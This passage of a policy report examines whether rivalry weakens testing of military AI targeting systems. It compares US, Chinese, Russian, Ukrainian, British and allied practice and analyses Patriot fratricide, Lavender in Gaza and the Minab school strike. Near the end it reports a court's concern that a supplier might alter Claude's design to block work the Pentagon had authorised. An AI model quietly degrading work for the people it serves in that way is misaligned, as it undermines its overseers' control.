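The database would be especially useful, because a unit that hears about a near miss elsewhere can switch off the same software before it causes an attack. The Barrier Removal Board can waive only requirements that are not in law, so it could not waive these rules once they were enacted. But the bill would rely on the test office to make sure that weapons work as expected, and the Pentagon wants to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

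The House committee's version has less detail on autonomous weapons and leaves more to the Pentagon. But it goes further by having the Pentagon extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning, including software that generates target lists, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The directive would then cover programs like Maven, which it currently leaves out. Congress had passed neither version by early September.

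### Do the documents blame rivals?

| Document | Change to testing or review | Reasons and references to rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, January 2023 | Requires realistic tests and, for some weapons, two senior reviews | Adversaries appear as something a weapon must withstand in tests |
| Test office memo, May 2025 | Cuts staff from 94 to 45 | Hegseth blamed redundant work that slowed deployment |
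| AI strategy, January 2026 | Creates a board that can waive non-statutory rules; sets a 30-day target for new models | "Race" five times and "adversaries" twice; names no foreign state |
| NSPM-11, June 2026 | Requires testing and control; orders a new version of the directive | Rivals are a reason for action in three sentences; names no foreign state |
| Counter-drone memo, November 2026 | Treats refusals and delays as risks | Hegseth cited the threat from small drones |

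Hegseth emphasised rivalry most in the January strategy, which refers to an "AI arms race". But in its opening paragraph, he wrote that the pace of innovation in America's private sector was fuelling the race. Wanting to keep up with American software companies would give the Pentagon a reason to hurry even if China had no military AI.

In NSPM-11, Trump accused unnamed competitors of using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". In the game between two armies, rushing can become the better choice for one side just because it believes the other is rushing. Trump used the accusation to argue for faster adoption, but the same memorandum calls for more testing. The outcome will depend more on which instruction officials take more seriously than on the memorandum's wording.

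Hegseth has linked rivals and targeting more directly in public. At a Senate hearing in the spring of 2026, he said of AI, "We absolutely have to stay ahead", and mentioned targeting cycles among its uses (Lee 2026, *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI*). Such statements make it likely that competition was one of his reasons for wanting speed. They are weaker evidence that competition led him to weaken oversight, because he justified the cut to the test office, which has the best-documented effect of the cuts, mainly as a way to remove redundant work.

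## Do China, Russia, Ukraine and US allies show the same pattern?

If rivalry lowers testing standards, it should do so in other countries too. China is the United States' closest competitor, so it should also lower its standards. Britain and France have less at stake in that contest and should take more time over testing. Russia and Ukraine are harder to interpret because they are at war, and an army at war would hurry even if its enemy had no AI.

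The fairest comparison is between each country and its own past, because an army that has always tested its weapons poorly may field dangerous ones without having lowered its standards.

### China

Chinese military writers expect future wars to be "intelligentised", with AI taking the role that information networks had in earlier "informatised" wars. They assume that officers and AI will share command decisions, each compensating for the other's weaknesses, as Iida explains in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* (2022).

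Chinese official statements say people should stay in charge of military AI. The Week's *Chinese military afraid of AI missteps?* (2025) describes a PLA warning to its forces that AI should guide battlefield decisions but not replace human judgment. In March 2026 Jiang Bin, a defence ministry spokesperson, said that all relevant weapon systems must stay under human control, according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). Jiang was answering a question about the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of American companies' AI, so the statement was also a criticism of a rival. The statement had little to do with verification, since a person can approve every strike that an untested system proposes.

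CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* found that Chinese experts worried that the PLA's military standards and its testing and evaluation were not robust enough. They also doubted the PLA's ability to develop trustworthy AI and to collect and manage military data. These doubts are a good reason to think that the PLA could field unreliable systems, but they do not show that competition weakened its testing.

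Poor testing could still make China more sensitive to competition, since an army loses little by skipping tests that catch few faults. But the PLA could respond to its experts' complaints by building better test ranges, which would give it more reason to wait for test results.

The PLA also lacks recent combat experience, and its writers often treat AI as a quick way to make up for this, according to the Takshashila Institution's *What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?* (2026). The Indian think tank warns that this approach may hide weaknesses in training, campaign planning and cooperation between services. Inexperience also makes verification harder, because while Ukrainian developers can compare a model's output with last month's strikes, Chinese developers have to rely on exercises, simulations and other countries' wars.

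China also has domestic reasons to automate. An essay in War on the Rocks links the PLA's growing use of AI to President Xi Jinping's purges of senior officers. According to the essay, Xi distrusts his commanders' competence and hopes that machines will compensate. The essay draws on about 57,000 articles about AI, command or party control that the army's newspaper published between 2018 and June 2026. Articles in an official newspaper are better evidence of what leaders want officers to believe than of why those leaders buy software.

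If the essay is right, distrust could speed up some kinds of automation and slow others. Software that lets Beijing follow a distant brigade's decisions strengthens political control, but party leaders may be reluctant to allow a swarm that chooses its own targets after losing its radio link, even if it works, because it weakens that control.

Norinco, a Chinese state-owned arms company, unveiled an autonomous combat vehicle powered by DeepSeek in early 2025, and Chinese military engineers are experimenting with swarms of aerial drones and land-based "robot wolves". In *AI Policies for Defense and Security*, a student research project at the University of Pennsylvania, Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) point out that none of these systems has been in combat. They quote a Brookings Institution assessment that outsiders cannot tell with high confidence whether China has fielded weapons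 with greater autonomy, or when it might. NBR's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* reaches a similar conclusion about AI throughout China's military, because reliable information is lacking.

The evidence from China neither confirms nor contradicts the theory. In the PLA's procurement documents, CSET found requests for targeting prototypes within three to six months. These deadlines are consistent with a race, but an army trying out many cheap ideas would set the same ones, and could then spend years testing the few that worked before fielding them.

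### Russia and Ukraine

Drones cause an estimated 70 to 80 per cent of casualties in the war between Russia and Ukraine, according to Grantland and colleagues. Waiting for a better-tested drone therefore does harm that it wouldn't do in peacetime, because soldiers die during the wait.

Volunteers and private companies began much of Ukraine's work on military AI. In April 2023 the government launched Brave1, a programme that brings developers together with officials and the armed forces to get new technology into use faster. Mind Foundry, a British company that sells AI to defence customers, describes Ukraine's policy in its overview *Defence and National Security AI Strategies* as avoiding overregulation and promoting rapid deployment. In June 2024 Ukraine created a separate branch of its armed forces, the Unmanned Systems Forces, partly to standardise the drones that had accumulated.

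Even with Brave1, the defence ministry has to certify a new drone for use and enter it in the military supply catalogue, a step called codification, before the state buys it in bulk.

Fast approval does not in itself mean low standards. If a new guidance module works for six months before Russian engineers find a way to defeat it, a 150-day series of trials would use up five of those months, and by the end the jamming in the trials would no longer match the jamming at the front. A shorter trial followed by close monitoring could give Ukraine better evidence of how the module performs in current conditions. The same 150 days would be about 4 per cent of the working life of a missile seeker that China or the United States means to keep for ten years.

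This difference helps separate the pressure to survive a war from the pressure of a long-term AI race. Ukraine would urgently want working drones even if Russia gave up AI, so its haste is strong evidence that war speeds up fielding but weak evidence about competition in AI. The years after a ceasefire would be more informative. If Ukraine then lengthened its trials, survival was probably the main cause of the haste. Short trials that continued for years would suggest a race or habit instead.

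Developers can quickly improve a design after it fails at the front, if they hear about the failure. Units earn points for confirmed hits and spend them on equipment in Brave1's online market, which gives them an incentive to send in footage of their attacks. They have less reason to document failures, such as a drone locking on to a bush. Developers who learned mainly from footage of hits would overestimate how well the drones work.

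Russia has also used simple programs for single tasks. Grantland and colleagues describe Glaz, which extracts coordinates from drone video, Groza, which calculates range and firing data, and ZOV Maps, which shows units their location. None of the three needs to choose a target. Their mistakes are fairly easy to notice because the drone crew can see where a shell aimed with the wrong coordinates lands. By 2025 Russia was collecting video, flight data, strike results and records of individual operators on a large scale to improve its methods.

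Both countries have also gone beyond such tools. In July 2026 a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three civilians, reportedly the first documented case in Ukraine of civilian deaths from a weapon with no human involvement (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026, *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*). The deaths do not show how thoroughly Russia had tested the drone, because even a well-tested weapon can kill civilians, especially if its owner accepts a high error rate.

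Ukraine requires a person to verify an interceptor drone's target, which shows that even a state fighting for survival can keep some safeguards. But Barrientos reports in *UK Military Looks At Allowing Lethal Strikes With Zero Human Intervention* that Ukraine has also deployed drones that hunt military targets without human confirmation. If so, the interceptor rule does not cover every Ukrainian weapon.

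### The United Kingdom

The UK Ministry of Defence sets out its rules for military AI in *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive known as JSP 936. Its cover note gives two aims: to adopt AI "at pace" so that Britain keeps its military edge, and to assure Parliament and the public that it is doing so safely. AGORA's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence (UK MoD)* lists the directive's principles as human centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability.

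JSP 936 is broader than the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 in one respect, because it covers digital systems as well as robots and autonomous systems, according to *Implementing Dependable AI in Defence*, a summary by the British law firm Burges Salmon. A program that only ranks targets therefore falls within it. Project teams have to set limits on how a system operates, monitor it in use and support their safety claims with evidence, some of it from suppliers. A companion handbook calls for evidence about the whole system, because information about the model alone is not enough, and treats assurance as a cycle that teams repeat.

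The ministry has put some of this into practice. Each of its major organisations has appointed a senior officer to oversee compliance, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*, which summarises the ministry's own progress report, *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). It would be more useful to know whether these officers have ever stopped or delayed a targeting system. PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, an automated summary of a research paper, mentions eight areas where the directive is difficult to apply, including how to manage evidence and how people work with AI.

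By December 2025 British officials were planning to update the policy. The UK Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) record that outside experts and company representatives advised focusing on "the ethical risks of not using AI", while staying aware of problems such as automation bias. This advice resembles the Pentagon's later instruction to record refusals of counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction". But the British panel also wanted ways for people to disagree with the AI, and a record of how many small AI-assisted steps had fed into a decision. The panel had last met in February, and its members asked to meet more often.

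The UK Ministry of Defence has sped up its purchasing. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) explains that since April 2026 the ministry has bought software, AI and off-the-shelf equipment through a three-month route. Contracts worth more than £20 million previously took an average of 6.5 years to award. The two figures cover different kinds of purchase, so the gain for a typical AI contract is probably smaller than the difference between them. Both measure the time needed to award a contract, so the ministry could save years of paperwork without cutting any trials. However, a supplier that wins a contract in three months has less time to produce evidence beforehand.

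On 10 June 2026, five days after Trump signed his memorandum on military AI, the defence secretary and four other British defence leaders told their staff that "We must adopt and exploit AI faster than our adversaries" (UK Ministry of Defence, *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence*, 2026). They announced a taskforce to work on intelligence, planning and swarms of uncrewed systems, and wanted staff to move away from "scepticism and occasional use of AI".

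The letter does not mention JSP 936, but it does cover assurance. It includes a promise of a legal and ethical framework and a plan to explore, with the government's AI Security Institute, ways to "rapidly evaluate any model, from any supplier for any task". That goal is as ambitious as the Pentagon's 30-day target for new models and raises the same doubts about how much a quick test can show.

### Britain's Digital Targeting Web

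The strongest pressure on British safeguards may come from the Digital Targeting Web, a project to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across the armed forces. The government promised a first working version in 2026 and the web itself in 2027. UK Defence Journal reported that one of the project team's principles was that "assurance, legalities, ethics and security must accelerate tempo, not constrain it".

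RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (August 2026) rejects that principle, arguing that legal reviews and technical checks add steps and so take time. This is convincing for checks during an attack, but less so for checks beforehand. If testers have already established that a detector fails in snow, an officer can immediately ignore its alerts on a snowy day. Months of testing delay deployment, but they can make later decisions quicker.

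The project's requirements for industry combine speed with some safeguards. One guiding principle in the UK Ministry of Defence's *The Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026) is "Assume automation; prove trust". Officials asked for software that automatically identifies possible targets and presents them to users. They also wanted people kept in the loop, audit trails, and tests against hostile interference.

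The requirements for finding targets and supporting decisions set no maximum false-alarm rate. An early document for suppliers might leave such limits to later contracts, and classification restricts how much detail it can include. But an audit trail only records mistakes, so a supplier could meet the requirements for explanations and complete records with a detector that is wrong two times out of three.

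Britain is also learning from Ukraine's war. Cole and Wilkinson report that in August 2026 it became the first foreign partner with access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, where it can train its systems on battlefield data. Footage of real Russian equipment under camouflage is better than anything a British test range can provide. It may be less useful for the first scenario in the Challenge Book, a NATO force in the High North, where the snow, light and terrain differ from those along most of the Ukrainian front.

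In November, RUSI's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web* recommended testing the system at realistic scale and adding skilled staff at the organisations that design, assure and operate it. It also advised officials to balance assurance with operational pace. With the deadline so close, a shortage of people to check the software could do more harm than any change to JSP 936.

The British government says it does not intend to develop fully autonomous weapons. But according to Barrientos, the armed forces minister, Al Carns, suggested that exceptional circumstances might justify removing people from targeting decisions. Doing so would call for more testing.

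Britain has kept its formal rules while giving officials more reasons to move quickly. None of these changes resembles the order to halve the Pentagon's test office. Cole and Wilkinson still call for mandatory testing and more openness about how the armed forces put AI into practice. Without published results, outsiders cannot tell how strictly project teams apply JSP 936.

### France and Australia

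France's defence ministry set out its approach in a 2019 report, before the full-scale war in Ukraine, arguing that France would lose its operational advantage if it failed to adopt AI. In 2024 France created AMIAD, an agency that develops AI for the armed forces, and it plans to invest €2 billion in defence AI by 2030. Its work with the French company Mistral AI began in areas such as maritime surveillance, with intelligence, cyber operations and networks to follow. That order gives engineers a chance to find faults before the software is used for anything close to a decision to strike.

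France also wants to depend less on foreign technology, including that of its allies. It might therefore hurry to replace an American program even if no enemy had a better one. Grantland and colleagues see a risk of errors where France has not clearly specified standards for testing, audits and oversight. The European Union's AI Act does not supply those standards, because it exempts systems used only for military purposes.

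Australia has a published method for identifying ethical and legal risks in military AI, but its government-wide AI policy does not apply to defence. The Cove has noted that published doctrine sets no standard for judging a commander who approves an AI-recommended strike in under 90 seconds. Neither France nor Australia has a clear earlier standard for measuring a decline.

### Does more competition mean less testing?

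The simplest version of the theory predicts the weakest standards in the United States and China, and firmer ones in states with less at stake. The evidence on rules partly fits this, since the Pentagon cut its testing staff while Britain kept JSP 936 and appointed people to apply it. But British leaders describe the need for speed much as Hegseth does. They may be reacting to Russia, which is closer to Britain than China is to the United States, or following their most important ally. They also have an economic motive. CSIS notes that the government counts AI among its priority industries for growth and tells departments to favour British suppliers.

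International commitments are equally uncertain evidence. In February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries at a summit signed a declaration on responsible military AI. The United States and China both declined, perhaps because they are rivals and neither wants to be constrained, but most of the other 48 countries that did not sign are not in an AI race.

The clearest evidence of the mechanism itself comes from RUSI's interviews with British practitioners. According to UK Defence Journal, some of them doubted the need for rigorous legal and ethical safeguards because Britain's enemies "do not feel bound by such rules", which would make slowing down an unacceptable risk. The army in the game reasons the same way when it rushes because it expects its rival to rush. Four technology and defence companies supported the research. Such companies can gain from faster purchases, so they had no obvious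 interest in a finding that makes haste look dangerous. The interviews do not show how common the view is, or whether anyone with authority over tests has acted on it.

Outsiders cannot yet compare how many trials Chinese and Russian officials planned with how many they completed. Britain could publish both numbers for its Digital Targeting Web without revealing how the software finds a target.

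## What happened when these systems were used in war, and was haste to blame?

Armies rarely publish how many planned trials they cancelled, but some of this information can come out after a disaster in war. Official inquiries established a good deal about the Patriot missile batteries that shot down allied aircraft in 2003. Most of the evidence about Israel's targeting software in Gaza, and about an American strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab, comes from anonymous officers and officials.

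### Patriot in 2003

Patriot is an American air defence system whose software can track an incoming object, classify it and launch an interceptor with little human involvement. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, found that Patriot batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending during the 2003 invasion. It counted eight successes and one probable success.

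Patriots also shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen. On the night of 22 March a battery in Kuwait hit a British Tornado returning from a mission, and on 2 April another battery hit a US Navy F/A-18. The system had misidentified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The crew that fired on the Tornado had about 60 seconds to decide, according to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004).

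US Central Command blamed the Tornado's transponder, the radio that replies when a battery signals a plane to identify itself. Aviation Week's *Aerospace Daily & Defense Report* noted its conclusion that the battery's crew had followed procedures and fired in "perceived self-defense". The Defense Science Board found that the whole allied identification system had performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that the problem had never received enough support to be fixed properly. Exercises had revealed this fault before the Army went to war, so more trials would only have confirmed it.

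The Army had also trained crews to trust the software, which ran largely on automatic. That would make sense under a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile the batteries engaged. The batteries shot down two allied planes, or about one for every 20,000 flights. But they engaged only nine missiles, so friendly aircraft were the targets in two of these 11 engagements, or 18 per cent. As in the launcher example, a crew deciding whether to trust an alarm needs the rate per engagement.

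Philip Coyle, a former head of the Pentagon's test office, asked in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* why Patriots were shooting at aircraft at all, since the coalition controlled the skies. The batteries had no orders to hunt aircraft, but their crews were allowed to defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, and the software had mislabelled the planes. Coyle's remedy, stricter rules for firing, would still have helped. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control. Operators would also need better data links, because someone who sees only one battery's radar has little to check the software against.

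CNAS (2017) called the causes "a complex mix of human and machine failures". A rush to field Patriot explains little, since engineers designed it in the 1970s. The crew had to hurry, but an unrepaired fault and procedures suited to a different kind of war made their mistake much more likely.

### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

Israel's army has used a program called the Gospel to propose buildings as targets and another, Lavender, to propose people. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that in the 2021 war in Gaza the Gospel produced 100 targets a day, whereas the army had previously found about 50 a year.

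Most public knowledge of Lavender comes from the journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call, in April 2024. The officers said Lavender scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and that it marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war that began in October 2023.

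By their account, the army did test the program about two weeks into the war. Staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and judged 90 per cent correct, and the army then approved wide use. The sample was large enough to give a useful estimate of the error rate. If staff checked 300 names and found 30 errors, the true rate was probably between 7 and 14 per cent.

The result was a less reliable guide to later use. One officer said the developers had included civil defence workers among the examples of Hamas operatives used to train Lavender. Officers also said the army changed the score a person needed to count as a target. Lowering that score adds people with weaker evidence against them, so an error rate measured at the old cut-off no longer applies.

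If one in ten of the 37,000 names was wrong, the list included 3,700 people who did not belong on it. The program reportedly drew on data about most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, so 3,700 errors would be a false-alarm rate of less than 0.2 per cent. As with Patriot, a tiny error rate across everyone the system examined meant a large error rate among those it flagged.

Officers told Abraham that they spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was male. At that speed, one person could approve the entire list in about 206 hours. They also said that in the first weeks commanders permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, and sometimes more than 100 for a senior militant commander. Those limits were policy and would have applied even if Lavender had never misidentified anyone.

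The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to verify each target independently. But in February 2023 the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, had told a conference in Tel Aviv about software that ranked people by their resemblance to known militants. He also stressed that people made the final decisions. His talk supports the officers' account of what the software did, though not their account of the 20-second reviews.

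Later reporting strengthened the evidence about policy more than about error rates. In December 2024 a New York Times investigation found that an order issued on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike, and that the army began tightening some rules that November. The army acknowledged its rules had changed but said its strikes were lawful. In April 2025 the newspaper reported, based on interviews with Israeli and American officials, that AI tools had sometimes led to mistaken identifications and civilian deaths.

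In August 2025, +972, Local Call and The Guardian reported on a classified Israeli database that listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead by that May. Gaza's health authorities had counted about 53,000 deaths by then, so named fighters made up 17 per cent of the total. The army disputed the figures, and some of the dead fighters may not have been in the database. The percentage also doesn't show how many deaths resulted from Lavender's mistakes, since it reflects permitted civilian casualties, artillery and every other kind of attack as well.

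If the officers' account is accurate, policy explains the harm better than a lack of testing, because commanders knew the error rate and accepted it. The officers also described constant pressure to produce more targets, but that pressure came from a war against Hamas, which had no comparable software.

### More than 1,000 targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. They had struck 13,000 by the end of the first month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reported that senior American officials said the Maven Smart System helped identify the most important targets and choose weapons for them.

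Reports conflict on how much the software did on its own. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays reports that the language model Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude did not directly create targets but helped identify points of interest. An analyst could turn a point of interest into a target after an hour's work or a glance, so how carefully people checked the results matters more than the difference between the two accounts.

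Officers could have spent more than the 86 seconds on each target, because many teams work at once and planners can examine a fixed building months before a war. But reviewers may still have had little time. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators had very little time to review the intelligence and that mistakes would follow.

Little is public about how the Pentagon tested Maven for work at this pace. The problem in Minab appears to have been that a building in an intelligence database had changed its use, and neither Maven's early object-recognition tests nor the 18th Airborne Corps' exercises would have detected that.

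### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least two missiles hit the Shajara Tayyiba elementary school. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian deaths, identified at least 157 people killed, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. Minab's prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 pupils, and Iranian state media had earlier reported 168. Teachers had started sending children home when they heard that war had begun, but many parents had half an hour or less to collect them.

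Weapons specialists identified fragments at the site as parts of a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that only the United States is known to have used in the war. President Trump denied American responsibility and said Iran was probably to blame. In May the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, told Congress that the deaths "correlated" with an American strike, but would not say the United States was at fault.

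The school building had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images show that by 2016 a wall separated it from the base. American officials told reporters in March that officers at Central Command had drawn up the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, which analyses foreign armed forces for the Pentagon. The agency had given less attention to Iran's navy than to its missiles, according to The New York Times.

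Anyone who looked again could have found the school. According to Reuters findings collected by Airwars, the school's website had years of photographs, a local business listing included the school, and its playground markings were visible in satellite images. According to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised by The Decoder, an American analyst flagged the changes at the site in 2019, but the note went unseen because the relevant computer systems were not connected.

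The best evidence of haste comes from three people who spoke to CNN. They said officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency", although the Pentagon's target-development platform displayed alerts about it (as relayed in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*). If they are right, the software flagged the problem and people dismissed it, which is nearly the opposite of automation bias. Staff can also get used to clicking past an alert if it appears beside hundreds of old records.

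### Was the software at fault?

The Pentagon has not settled the matter publicly. Investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April, and an official said the later delay was because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes, according to Egypt Independent. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November.

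In March, House Democrats asked whether Maven had identified the school as a target (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*). Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the site. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) describes a Pentagon investigation that found that outdated intelligence and AI-assisted targeting both contributed to the strike. O'Connor cites media reports of over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

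People who spoke to Semafor blamed human failures and old information for the deadly strike on a school in Iran (*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). Reviewers who saw only the old record had little reason to doubt that the building was military, and it is unclear whether anyone asked to compare it with newer images. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision (EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026)).

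These accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. Maven, working as designed, could have taken a false record from the database and ranked it high on a list, and an officer could then have approved it. In that case, Palantir could truthfully deny a software fault. But a targeting system that treats a ten-year-old record as no less reliable than a new one is poorly designed, whoever entered the record. Tests that plant false targets among real ones should include outdated records.

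The lack of a software fault would not excuse the strike either. The law of war requires all feasible precautions, and Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that relying on outdated intelligence showed a failure to take them. EconoTimes reported that a United Nations mission found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

Bad data is the best-supported explanation for Minab. Haste probably removed the last chance to catch the mistake, but it cannot explain why a record had been wrong for about a decade, or why nobody saw an analyst's note for more than six years.

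### How speed multiplies a small error

Besides adding wrong strikes at any given error rate, speed lets an army repeat a mistake many times before anyone discovers it. If *e* is the share of targets that are wrong, *r* the number of strikes a day and *t* the number of days before someone finds the fault and corrects it, then:

wrong strikes before correction = *e* × *r* × *t*

The table shows the expected number of wrong strikes at different speeds if one record in 200 is out of date. That proportion is invented, but the rate of 430 a day is roughly the average for the first month of the war on Iran.

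| Strikes a day | Fault corrected after one week | Fault corrected after four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 14 |
| 430 | 15 | 60 |
| 1,000 | 35 | 140 |

An army that carries out 20 strikes a day and investigates quickly may correct its database after a single tragedy, but at 1,000 strikes a day it would have to find the fault within five hours to do equally well. The Minab investigation began to produce evidence of outdated intelligence about a week after the strike, which is quick for a military inquiry but slow compared with the pace of the bombing.

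Faster checking would need more people. If comparing old and new satellite images took 30 minutes a target, checking 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or one eight-hour shift for about 63 analysts. The Pentagon could manage that before a war it had chosen to start. It would be much harder to sustain once the fighting began, because new targets would arrive every day and last week's images might be out of date.

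Larry Lewis, an analyst who briefed the Defense Science Board on the Patriot shootdowns, has spent much of his career studying such mistakes. He told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI which merely copies existing military tasks can speed up that kind of error. He thinks checking the results afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine made the decision. He also said that armed forces rarely ask for features to prevent civilian harm, so developers do not supply them.

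Central Command seems to have used much of the time that Maven saved to hit more targets rather than to recheck each one. By July, Cooper had told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, according to people who spoke to the news site Axios.

### Did competition between states cause any of this?

The Patriot case offers the least support for blaming rivalry. Fear of a strong enemy may help explain why the Army designed the system for heavy missile attacks and automatic firing, but not why it left a known fault in the identification system for years. An Army worried about a capable rival should have been more eager to fix the fault, since it would have brought down more aircraft in a bigger war.

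The shock of the Hamas attack and the demand for targets are enough to explain the hurry in Gaza. Israel competes with Iran and sells weapons abroad, so it had other reasons to develop the software before the war. But nothing in the officers' accounts suggests that commanders accepted 20-second reviews because another state had better AI.

The war on Iran comes closest to fitting the theory because of its timing. Seven weeks before the attack, Hegseth had told Pentagon staff to prioritize speed and treat delay as the greater risk, and his department had already cut the staff who work to prevent civilian harm. Someone who dismissed a warning for expediency would have been acting in the spirit of those instructions. In March, Cooper praised AI tools for helping leaders to decide "faster than the enemy can react".

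But the enemy in that sentence was Iran, and any commander wants to outpace an opponent in battle. The Pentagon had been developing Maven since 2017, the false record was even older, and officers may have skipped checks simply to have enough targets ready for the first day. Minab was the kind of deadly mistake that Khlaaf and Myers West feared, but no public evidence links the decision to ignore the warnings to China.

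A written order to shorten a test or skip a check, with the reason included, would help distinguish these causes. If the CNN sources are right, the Pentagon's unpublished findings on Minab may show who dismissed the warnings and what reason they gave.

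## What could relieve the pressure, and has any of it worked?

Suppliers, legislatures and foreign governments have tried to restrain military AI, but there is no public evidence that any of them has made an army test a targeting system for longer. The AI company Anthropic refused two military uses of its models, and the Pentagon excluded the company. In November 2026, states meeting in Geneva agreed to two more years of talks on autonomous weapons but did not promise a treaty.

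### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and the mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth's "any lawful use" rule of January 2026 did not allow either prohibition.

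Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) describes what followed, based on a court opinion. On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept the new terms. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that the use of Claude, Anthropic's language model, was a significant supply chain risk. Three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

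Claude was reportedly running inside Maven when the war on Iran began, between the refusal and the declaration. Anthropic's terms apparently allowed this because officers still approved the targets. The ban on autonomous warfare therefore did not cover the decision-support systems that do most automated targeting work today.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two legal powers. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one of the designations unlawful, and on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, explains that the California judge thought the Pentagon had punished the company for criticising its views on AI. In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate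 Claude's design" to block work the Pentagon considered authorised. Neither court based its ruling on whether a language model is reliable enough to control a weapon.

The September ruling lets the Pentagon continue removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work. The 180 days planned for the removal had ended on 2 September, so it was apparently behind schedule, possibly because of the lawsuits. Anthropic said after the ruling that it was considering further review.

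### Can one company's refusal slow adoption?

A supplier's refusal makes little difference to an army that can buy something similar elsewhere. Google's departure from Project Maven did not stop the project, and the Pentagon turned to other vendors after its dispute with Anthropic.

Suppose only five companies could supply a suitable model, and each has a 50 per cent chance of refusing a particular use. If they decide independently, the chance that all five refuse, leaving the military without a supplier, is 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent. Real companies influence one another's decisions. A refusal by one might encourage employees elsewhere to demand the same, but it also makes the contract more valuable to any company still willing to sign.

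Switching suppliers takes time because staff have to connect the new model to their data, learn how it fails and repeat the trials. If the Pentagon rushed the change, units could end up with a less tested model than the old one.

Trump's June memorandum on military AI, NSPM-11, makes companies' refusals less effective. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit the government's use of their technology, and quickly bring in several competing suppliers. In his essay in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, draws attention to the memorandum's ban on "kill switches", which forbids suppliers to disable, degrade or materially change a system in use without the government's knowledge and approval. The ban could help verification by preventing unannounced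 updates.

Letting suppliers set limits also raises a democratic objection, since voters cannot remove a company's chief executive. Nguyen argues that Congress should decide what military AI may do, though a supplier may know better where its own model fails. Horowitz asks how the United States benefits from losing the talent and technology of a leading AI company.

### What legislatures can require

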